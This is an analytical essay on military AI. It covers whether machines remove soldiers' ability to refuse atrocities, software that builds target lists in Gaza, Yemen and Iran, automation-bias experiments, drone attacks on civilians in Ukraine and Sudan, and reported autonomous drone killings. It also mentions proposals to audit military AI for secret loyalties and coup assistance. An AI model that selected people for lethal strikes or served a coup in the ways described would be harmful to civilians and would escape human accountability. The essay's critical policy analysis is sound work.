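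Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, and step 3 is only partly true of today's machines. Drones can kill, but soldiers also guard prisoners, search houses and hold streets, and machines that could do those jobs are at an early stage. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, from November 2026, mentions packs of Chinese robot dogs armed with rifles and cites a *Financial Times* report that a US start-up was in talks to supply the Israeli military with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for Gaza's tunnels, possibly for combat. A government that only wants to kill people or drive them off the streets needs fewer of these abilities than one that wants to govern a hostile city.

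The people who maintain and update an automated force could still refuse. A small technical staff could have considerable power if its members are hard to replace and one of them can ground hundreds of machines. But they would have to know what the machines are for and be willing to act, and Milgram's result for supporting tasks gives little reason for confidence that they would refuse.

### Arkin's case for machine restraint

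People sometimes refuse to commit atrocities, but they also commit atrocities that nobody ordered. For this reason, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin reasons that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. He adds that a robot feels no anger, does not take revenge for a dead friend, and could watch the soldiers around it and report what they do.

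Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those figures also count against step 2 of the refusal argument, since they suggest that many witnesses would keep quiet.

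Part of Arkin's case supports keeping soldiers at a distance more than it supports autonomy. A remote drone pilot is also in no physical danger and can wait just as a robot can, but can still refuse. Arkin does have a point about anger and revenge, which a pilot may feel even from far away. But that point depends on software that can recognise civilians and people who are surrendering, which remains hard in populated areas.

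Browning distinguishes massacres such as My Lai, which grew out of "battlefield frenzy" among soldiers embittered by their losses, from "atrocity by policy", which calm people carried out under government orders. Machines without anger could prevent some killings of the first kind. But the men at Józefów were not angry, and most had never been in combat. Without emotion, Trapp would not have wept, and his men would not have felt the disgust that made some of them stop.

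The value of building restraint into a weapon depends on who gives the orders and who controls the software. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any attack the laws of war forbid, but the design lets a human operator override it after accepting responsibility. The program could help an army that wants to obey the law, but a government that wants civilians dead could use the override or leave the program out.

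Roth quotes an Israeli soldier who put more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had just lost a friend: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Roth replies that people still decide how much evidence is enough to mark someone as a fighter and how many errors to tolerate, and that they may make those choices in anger. That seems right, and it means a single vengeful decision could affect every target the system handles, while a vengeful soldier can harm only the people within reach.

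### Use against a state's own population

Much of the evidence on refusal comes from cases in which governments faced their own citizens, often outside any war. Riots and protests do not by themselves amount to armed conflict, so human rights law applies instead of the laws of war. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), Human Rights Watch complained that the debate over autonomous weapons had largely ignored their likely use beyond the battlefield.

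Human rights law is much stricter about killing than the law of war. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, and the rule of proportionality allows some civilian deaths. Under the UN's 1990 principles on the use of force by law enforcement officials, police may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, so nobody is a lawful target because of the group they belong to.

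Autonomous weapons are poorly suited to applying these rules. Their target profiles describe what a person looks like or is carrying, but under the law, whether killing is permitted depends on what the person is about to do and whether anything short of killing would stop them. Human Rights Watch adds that such weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones and would be incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly. A machine might one day recognise a gunman who is firing into a crowd, but one that can only shoot could not negotiate or make an arrest.

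Protest can quickly become war. In Syria, the military attacked peaceful protesters in 2011, and the conflict soon became a civil war, to which the laws of war applied. Human rights law still applies in war, but a government has an obvious reason to describe an uprising as one. The text that negotiators agreed on in Geneva in September 2026 covers only armed conflict, as Roth points out, so it would not protect a crowd of protesters in Tahrir Square.

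Automated forces could also suppress a population without killing many people. Chin and colleagues expect fewer uprisings where security forces are personally loyal to the ruler, partly because people stay at home when they believe the troops will shoot. Protesters can hope that some soldiers will change sides, especially if they have friends or relatives in the ranks, but they can't hope for that from machines. A government might therefore need to use automated forces only once to deter later protests.

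Human rights law limits how a state may treat its own people, but a ruler who orders killings often controls the police and courts that would have to enforce it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards adopted before governments automate their forces. They propose that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers. These measures would give the machines and the institutions around them some of the power to refuse. They could work in a country where courts and legislatures can still overrule the leader, but a dictator would have little reason to adopt them.

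## Software that draws up target lists

People can refuse to take part in an unlawful strike only if they can tell something is wrong with it. An officer who gets a name, an address and a few seconds to decide may approve the killing of a paramedic without knowing he is one. Decision-support systems can take away much of what that officer would need to object. Most of the public evidence about them comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and from the US air campaigns in Yemen in 2025 and Iran in 2026.

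### From surveillance data to a strike

Software that ranks people starts with data about a whole population, such as phone records, contacts, photographs and addresses. Intelligence staff give it examples of people they already believe to be fighters, and it finds features these people share. It then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the examples. An officer sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. Analysts then locate each person, often with more software. Finally, officers check the target, estimate how many civilians are nearby, choose a weapon, and approve or reject the strike.

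Many people may handle a single target. In the US military, they have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). But each tends to work from what the previous one passed on, so an early mistake can survive several reviews.

The table shows where in the process civilians can end up on the target list. Its examples come from Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of target selection in Gaza.

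| Step | How a civilian can become a target |
|---|---|
| Examples | Staff label civil defence workers as fighters, and the software learns to look for people like them |
| Features | A fighter's relative has similar contacts, or someone now uses a phone that a fighter once owned |
| Threshold | An officer lowers it to get more targets, which lets in people with weaker links |
| Location | The fighter has given the phone to a son or brother, or has left the house |
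| Civilian estimate | Software undercounts the people in the building |
| Approval | The officer checks too little to notice any of the earlier mistakes |

### Why most of a list can be wrong

Even accurate software can produce a bad list if it searches a large population for a few people. Suppose 100,000 adults live in an area and 1,000 of them are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and, by mistake, only 2% of everyone else.

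- Correct names: 90% of 1,000 fighters = 900
- Wrong names: 2% of 99,000 civilians = 1,980
- Share of the list that is right: 900 ÷ 2,880 = 31%

The civilians outnumber the fighters by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them puts more names on the list than a high success rate among the fighters. Statisticians call the fighters' share of the population the base rate. If 10,000 of the 100,000 adults were fighters, the same software would produce a list that was 83% right.

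A quick check can leave many civilians on the list. Suppose the list names 900 fighters, all of them men, and 1,980 civilians, half of them women. An officer who rejects every woman removes 990 civilians but leaves 990 civilian men, so more than half of the remaining names are still wrong.

A stricter threshold would do more to reduce errors. If the software flagged only 0.1% of civilians and 60% of fighters, the list would hold 600 fighters and 99 civilians, so 86% of the names would be right. But the army would miss 400 fighters, and commanders who are short of targets may not accept that.

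These figures also show why "90% accurate" can mislead. In the example, the software finds 90% of the fighters, but only 31% of the people it names are fighters. Anyone judging such a system needs to know which percentage its users measured.

### Lavender, The Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Journalists have reported on three Israeli systems in particular. The Gospel marks buildings that the military believes fighters use. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military has openly credited the system with finding targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. Lavender marks people. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people on the target list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home.

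*The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book, supports part of the account of Lavender. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, wrote it under a pen name. He called people a "bottleneck" in producing targets and explained how to build a machine that could produce tens of thousands. Its clues could include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. He expected people to keep deciding whether to attack.

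The other set consists of the slides and video of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who headed the same unit's centre for data science and AI. He described a system that learns the features of known Hamas members and ranks other Palestinians by how similar they are to those members, and said that the military had used it in May 2021. He, too, stressed that people made the decisions. These documents are good evidence that the military had built such a system before the war, but they don't show how officers used it after October 2023.

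For that, the evidence is the word of six intelligence officers, all anonymous, who told +972 Magazine that they had worked with these systems during the war. Their main claims were:

- **People marked.** Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. One of them, "B.", a senior officer, called this the peak and said the number rose and fell with the threshold.
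- **Sampled error rate.** About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without looking at the evidence behind each name.
- **Time for review.** B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just to make sure that it was a man.
- **Civilian deaths permitted.** One officer said the army allowed up to 20 for each junior target, and another said 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. For a few senior commanders, it was more than 100.

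The sample measured the share of names on the list that were correct, the more useful of the two percentages. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people had no link to Hamas. The true number could well be higher, because officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and a lower threshold normally adds more wrong names than right ones. The sample also tested for links to Hamas, a looser standard than being a fighter. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

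The Israeli military rejects most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that combines intelligence from different sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm rather than apply a fixed ratio to a whole class of targets. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons in houses, schools and hospitals. The six officers partly agreed with that last point, but said the army had often chosen to bomb men at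 home, in houses from which nobody was fighting.

Some of these statements can be reconciled. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. The rules require an independent check, but officers may not have had time to make one. Three officers also said they used only unguided bombs on junior targets, while the military said that most of its munitions were guided. Both claims could be true, and both are compatible with a US intelligence estimate, reported by CNN, that about 45% were unguided.

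The military's denial that any system tries to predict who is a militant is harder to accept, because Col. Yoav described a system that did almost exactly that. Perhaps the military no longer used it in 2023, or perhaps it doesn't regard a score as a prediction. The figures for review time and permitted deaths are less well supported, since each depends on the memory of one or two people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) was more definite and found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

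No public count separates deaths caused by these systems from other deaths in the bombing. UN figures cited by +972 Magazine show that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. That fits the officers' account of strikes on family homes, but it doesn't show who or what put those homes on a list. The officers also said the army later stopped the mass bombing of junior suspects at home. One of them, "E.", said the practice lasted only a week or two and ended mainly because the army wanted to save bombs.

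### Does a person catch the mistakes?

B. said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping approvals. Experiments on automation bias test whether people contribute more when they have a real chance to disagree with a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants could change their answers after getting advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more likely to over-rely on AI, at least if it gives them confidence without much understanding.

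The psychologist Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated the decision to kill more closely in another experiment from 2024. Participants briefly saw aerial images with symbols marking enemies and allies, then decided from memory whether to fire a missile at one of them. A robot gave a random opinion and let them reconsider. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the participants had seen pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians and seemed to take the task seriously.

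Both experiments used ordinary people, who might be easier to sway than professionals. In 2025, Salatino and colleagues tested military cadets, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be hurt. Sometimes they had an aggressive or a cautious AI adviser. Its advice influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets felt less responsible for the outcome when working with either one.

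Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem, judging by a medical trial from the same year. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the others.

None of these four studies reproduces wartime conditions, but reviewers in a targeting room probably do worse than the participants did. The doctors had far more than 20 seconds for each patient, and no participant had to answer to an impatient commander for disagreeing.

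### Maven in Yemen and Iran

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff find targets, compare them and plan attacks. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped locate rocket launchers in Yemen.

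The larger campaign there, Operation Rough Rider, lasted from 15 March to early May 2025 and was aimed at the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country. Four bodies have counted the civilians it killed:

- The Pentagon acknowledged 153 deaths in three strikes. It was still reviewing 15 other incidents in August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US killed 153 civilians in three strikes on Yemen in 2025*.
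- Brown University's Costs of War Project and the Yemeni group Mwatana counted 208, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026) reported.
- Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counted 224, according to The Guardian. That was almost as many as in the previous 23 years of US attacks in Yemen.
- The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238.

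These counts differ less than they seem to, because the Pentagon's covers only three attacks. All four record who died but not how planners found the targets, so they can't show whether Maven contributed.

The evidence about Iran is more detailed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials involved in it anonymously described its findings to reporters, whose account appeared in the Los Angeles Times.

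The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. Staff later entered the old listing into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven's output included the school as a recommended target for the first day.

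The officials said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir seems to be right that Maven didn't introduce the mistake, which was in the database before Maven processed it. But people had stopped looking for such mistakes partly because they thought the software would catch them, which is an example of automation bias.

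The planners were also in a hurry and short of staff. US and Israeli forces had to be ready to hit a huge number of sites at once, and American planners used Maven to cut hours of list-making to minutes. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the error, and at that pace it might not have. If each target took an hour to check, the original ten people would have needed 100 hours each to check 1,000 targets.

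A UN fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly than the American officials, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It reached this finding because those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead without the target verification that the laws of war require (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The White House and the State Department dismissed the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also said that US intelligence had suggested a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the officials' account doesn't mention. If that is true, the old database entry was not the only reason for the attack.

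Minab was the worst known case of many. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a joint report with two other groups, identified at least 130 incidents in which US or Israeli strikes reportedly killed or injured civilians between 28 February and 23 March. Human Rights Activists in Iran, one of those groups, counted at least 1,443 civilian deaths. The report attributed the harm to outdated intelligence and misidentification, but also to poor warnings, large explosives in crowded areas and attacks on infrastructure that civilians use, so better target lists could prevent only some of these deaths.

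### Software, target policy or tempo?

In Gaza, the army's decision to strike men at home probably explains more of the harm than Lavender's mistakes do. "A.", one of the officers, gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the army carried out 100 such strikes using a list that was 90% right, and everyone in the houses died, it would kill 90 Hamas members, ten wrongly listed men, and 1,000 other people. A perfect list would prevent ten of the strikes and reduce civilian deaths from 1,010 to 900. Attacking the same men away from their families could spare nearly all of the 1,000.

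The US military had a different limit on expected civilian deaths in its war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and software did not set the limit in either army. Peter Gersten, a general who helped run that campaign, said that an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Centcom, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

But Israel could hardly have carried out such a permissive policy on this scale without automation. In earlier wars, officers spent a long time on each of a few dozen senior commanders before approving an attack on them at home. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 people in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take about 18 years of full-time work. The software also let fairly junior officers make very large decisions. One said he had added about 1,200 people to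 the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Tempo, the pace at which commanders demand strikes, causes harm through its effect on the other two factors. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets and that officers lowered the threshold to supply them. In Iran, the rush left less time to check old records and made staff more dependent on Maven.

US strikes in Yemen show that the pace of strikes alone does not explain how many civilians die. The Costs of War figures imply that US strikes killed five civilians between late 2023 and January 2025, and 208 during Trump's campaign in spring 2025. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Trump had launched two to three times as many strikes as Biden. By these figures, deaths rose about 40-fold while strikes at most tripled. Other counts of the strikes differ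 widely, but none comes close to a 40-fold increase.

Finucane also pointed to Trump's willingness to bomb more crowded areas, and two attacks account for most of the difference. One killed 80 people at Ras Isa, a working fuel port, most of them employees, according to Airwars (2025). Bombing a port full of workers was a policy choice that better recognition software would not have changed. The other attack killed 68 African migrants in a detention centre that Red Cross officials had visited routinely. A system that checked proposed targets against known civilian sites might have saved them.

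### How such systems could reduce harm

People made deadly targeting errors long before Maven and have made them since. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after Americans misidentified their target. A fair test of targeting software would compare it with analysts who are tired, rushed and working from incomplete files, and count the civilians each puts in danger.

Software has advantages in that comparison. It can search far more records than a person can, detect when two databases disagree, and check every target against recent images. A program with access to both systems could have matched the analyst's 2019 note to the school's entry in seconds. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

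The Israeli military similarly claims that The Gospel reduces civilian casualties, but this is hard to assess without figures for comparable strikes planned by older methods. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, but concludes that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

A commander using this software can set a high threshold for inclusion, demand a second source for every name and spend the hours saved looking for civilians, or can spend those hours attacking more targets. Automation bias might even help in the first case, because reviewers who tend to accept the software's recommendations would also tend to heed its warnings. But those warnings protect civilians only if somebody has time to read them and the authority to cancel the strike.

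## Drones used against civilians, and drones that choose their own targets

The pilot of a small attack drone can usually see who is below and can call off the attack until the last few seconds. This has done little to protect civilians in and around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine. Russian forces withdrew from the city across the Dnipro River in November 2022. Since mid-2024, Russian pilots on the far bank have watched people through live cameras as they were walking, cycling, driving or gardening, and have then attacked them.

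### The attacks around Kherson

The fullest account comes from the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. For *They are hunting us* (May 2025), the Commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and pinpointed the location of 124 of them. It found attacks in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of riverbank. By October 2025 the Commission had interviewed 226 people and traced the attacks along more than 300 kilometres, across three regions. Local authorities there counted more than 200 civilians killed and more than 2,000 injured since July 2024.

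Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) covers only one district of Kherson and the neighbouring suburb of Antonivka. Its researchers interviewed 59 people, analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military, and documented at least 45 strikes that appeared to target civilians or civilian property deliberately. The city council told them drones had killed at least 30 civilians in Kherson between May and mid-December 2024. The Commission's total is much higher because it covers three regions and a longer period.

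Channels linked to the drone units posted hundreds of videos from the drones' cameras, showing what the attackers saw, which investigators rarely learn. One channel boasted that it had "eliminated with precision" a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle, who survived and described the attack to the Commission. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scenes it investigated. Other posts declared much of the city a "red zone" where any vehicle was a target. Human Rights Watch points out that these posts were not lawful warnings, because civilians who stay in a dangerous area keep their protection.

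The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder, which covers killings that are part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. In October it added the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, because it believed the attacks were part of a policy to drive people out. Antonivka's population of 4,570 fell by about half between May and December 2024. Human Rights Watch more cautiously described "apparent" crimes against humanity. Neither body is a court, so these findings are not criminal convictions.

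Individual pilots clearly meant to hit civilians, but the evidence for a policy is less direct. The Commission cited no order to attack civilians. It inferred a policy because units spread along a long front used the same methods for more than a year under a single command, and it knew of no attempt by Russian authorities to stop them. In July 2025 the force's commander, Mikhail Teplinsky, told Russia's defence minister about a control system that let the force use drones "according to a unified plan" and keep track of their use. His account makes it hard to believe that senior officers had no idea what their drones were doing, but he was describing drone operations in general, so it doesn't prove that he ordered the killing of civilians.

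Russia denies deliberately targeting civilians, as Fletcher (2025) reported in *Russian drone strikes in Ukraine are war crimes, UN commission says*. It does not recognise the UN Commission, and by September 2026 it had ignored 41 of the Commission's appeals, according to Pitsuriak and Kovalenko of the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Russia has also accused Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory. The Commission investigated but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the area, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia.

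In a separate count covering all of Ukraine, UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 334 of these deaths, 179 of them in the Kherson region, as Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reported. The other 61 people presumably died in occupied territory, so Ukrainian drones have probably killed civilians too, whether deliberately or not.

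Short-range drones killed 418 civilians in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, more than in the first 38 months of the war, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). July was the worst month so far, with 111 deaths (Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*). In October, short-range drones killed 68 civilians, while long-range missiles and drones killed 177, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). These totals do not separate deliberate attacks from other strikes. October was quieter in the Kherson region, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire, but explosives dropped from a drone killed a 59-year-old man there on 26 November, according to prosecutors (UA.News' *In Komyshany, in the Kherson region, a Russian drone killed a local*).

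### Drone strikes in Sudan

In Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023, single drone attacks have killed far more people than any described in Kherson. In January 2025 a strike on the Saudi hospital in El Fasher, a city the RSF was besieging, killed about 70 people. In September a drone hit a mosque in the same city during dawn prayers and killed about 70 more. In December, strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, in South Kordofan, killed 114 people, 63 of them children, according to the World Health Organization. Its director-general said rescuers were attacked as they moved the wounded. Local officials and medical groups blamed the RSF for all three attacks.

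These three attacks killed about 250 people, more than the authorities in the three Ukrainian regions had counted in over a year. Piloted drones can therefore cause mass casualties when they strike crowded buildings, even without a swarm or software choosing the targets. Nobody has produced evidence that software picked the targets in these attacks. The evidence about intent is weaker than in Kherson, because few investigators can reach these places and no comparable collection of pilots' videos shows what the attackers saw. Still, repeated strikes on a hospital and on rescuers are hard to explain as accidents.

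### Why jamming favours autonomy

Most piloted drones depend on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and one carrying video back. Jamming drowns out these signals with radio noise. Both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

Some responses to jamming keep the pilot in control. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. It also links drones in networks that relay one another's signals. With last-stage guidance, a drone needs its radio link only until the pilot has marked a target. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry reported that successful strikes with such guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. At the time it was testing drones that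 had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. The ministry says that a person still decides whether to attack.

Last-stage guidance fails if jamming starts before the software can lock on to the target. If a pilot loses the picture two kilometres from a vehicle, but the software can only lock on from 500 metres, the pilot has no chance to mark the target. The army can send the drone to stored coordinates, but the vehicle may have moved. If no cable or relay can restore the link, the remaining option is to let the software search for something that looks like a target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

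Another reason for armies to cut the link is that pilots have become prime targets, according to the New York Times investigation republished by The San Juan Daily Star. A drone that sends and receives no signals does not help the enemy find its crew, and it needs no pilot once it is in the air.

Jamming makes autonomy more attractive but not inevitable. As Outlook India stresses, a drone can fly through jamming while a person still chooses its target. Jammers can protect civilians in a town from radio-controlled drones, but they also give attackers a reason to build drones without radio links, against which jammers are much less useful.

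### Evidence of autonomous killing

The earliest disputed case of autonomous killing comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, during fighting in 2020, drones and autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone, and wrote that users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and it published no evidence that the drones had been operating autonomously at the time, but some news outlets announced that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to choose the target.

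Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, made a more direct claim about a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024. He described the test to *New Scientist* in June 2026 at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London (*Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026)). He said the army sent ten drones to the front line in a mode that let software find and attack targets with no connection to an operator. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

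The drones sent back no live video. Reconnaissance later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a truck, according to Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, but something else could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the story. However, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers autonomously as early as 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*). He may have meant the same test, but his statement makes it more likely that something like this happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm, but none of these accounts describes them sharing information, so they may have been only a salvo.

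Investigators know much more about the strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. About six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing model that the Commission of Inquiry had already listed among the weapons Russian pilots used against civilians along the Dnipro.

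Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They found cameras and a small consumer computer with unencrypted files, but no antennas. The table lists what they could learn from each finding.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group in flight | No pilot was steering by radio | Whether stored coordinates or target-recognition software guided the final approach |
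| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could follow a planned route by camera | How it chose what to hit |
| Code for the kinds of object to recognise and attack | The software could pick a target by itself | Whether it did so on this flight, and which object it picked |

The code is the most important evidence, because a drone without antennas might be flying to a fixed point. Nobody outside the investigation has been able to check the code, at least from what the newspaper published. Investigators believe, based on the drone's training, that it was heading for propane tanks, but it never reached them. Meduza (2026) reports that officials showed reporters two other drones that were largely intact, and that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

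The conclusion that the drone was built to choose its own target is nevertheless well supported by the missing antennas, the silent flight and the code. It also fits with Ukrainian officials' belief that Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, aiming at military recruitment offices but also at fuel pumps and propane tanks. The San Juan Daily Star reports that it is unclear why Russia chose these targets. Ukraine has run similar tests against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths.

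It is less clear whether the drone was "fully autonomous". Operators had picked this petrol station, and the software had to find an object within it. If the station was the target, the software was only choosing where to hit it, and the weapon might count as semi-autonomous. Hindustan Times describes the operators as sending a drone to an area "without designating a target". That description seems better, because no person had chosen a particular tank and the operators could not know what the software would find. But the software had a much smaller choice than it would have had if it were searching a whole city.

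The drone killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia because it hit a building on its way to something else, not because its software chose them. A pilot might have seen the building in time to avoid it, though piloted drones crash too. The deaths are evidence that an autonomous weapon can kill civilians when it goes wrong, and that Russia was willing to test one in a city, but they are not evidence of a weapon that seeks out people to kill.

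Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the New York Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone that picked its own target had killed civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) made a broader claim, reporting that experts believe these are the first deaths of any kind that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Neither claim covers Ukrainian weapons. If mines count as autonomous weapons, as the International Committee of the Red Cross holds, then autonomous weapons have been killing civilians for generations.

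### What autonomy would change in a campaign like Kherson's

An attacker using drones that choose their own targets would need fewer pilots, but this may matter less than it seems. In August 2024 the governor of the Kherson region said that Russian forces had attacked it with drones about 3,300 times in 30 days, or 110 times a day. If each crew could carry out five attacks a day, 22 crews would be enough. Russia can plainly find that many willing crews, so a shortage of pilots does not protect Kherson. Needing fewer pilots would matter more if an army wanted to attack ten or twenty cities this way at once.

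The 3,300 attacks in the governor's figures killed seven people and injured 112, which is about one death for every 470 attacks. At that rate, killing 1,000 people would take about 470,000 attacks. A campaign meant only to kill could take far fewer attacks per death, because many of these attacks were probably aimed at buildings or vehicles rather than people. But an attacker who no longer needed pilots would still need a very large supply of drones.

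Autonomous targeting could make a bigger difference to the distance at which drones threaten civilians. Human Rights Watch puts the usual range of the drones used in Kherson at between 5 and 25 kilometres, and many residents have escaped the worst danger by moving a few kilometres further from the river. A drone that needs no radio link can go as far as its battery or fuel allows. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia showed no gain in range, because the station was well within reach of piloted drones. But if longer-range drones could recognise people or cars by themselves, moving to the next district would no longer offer much safety.

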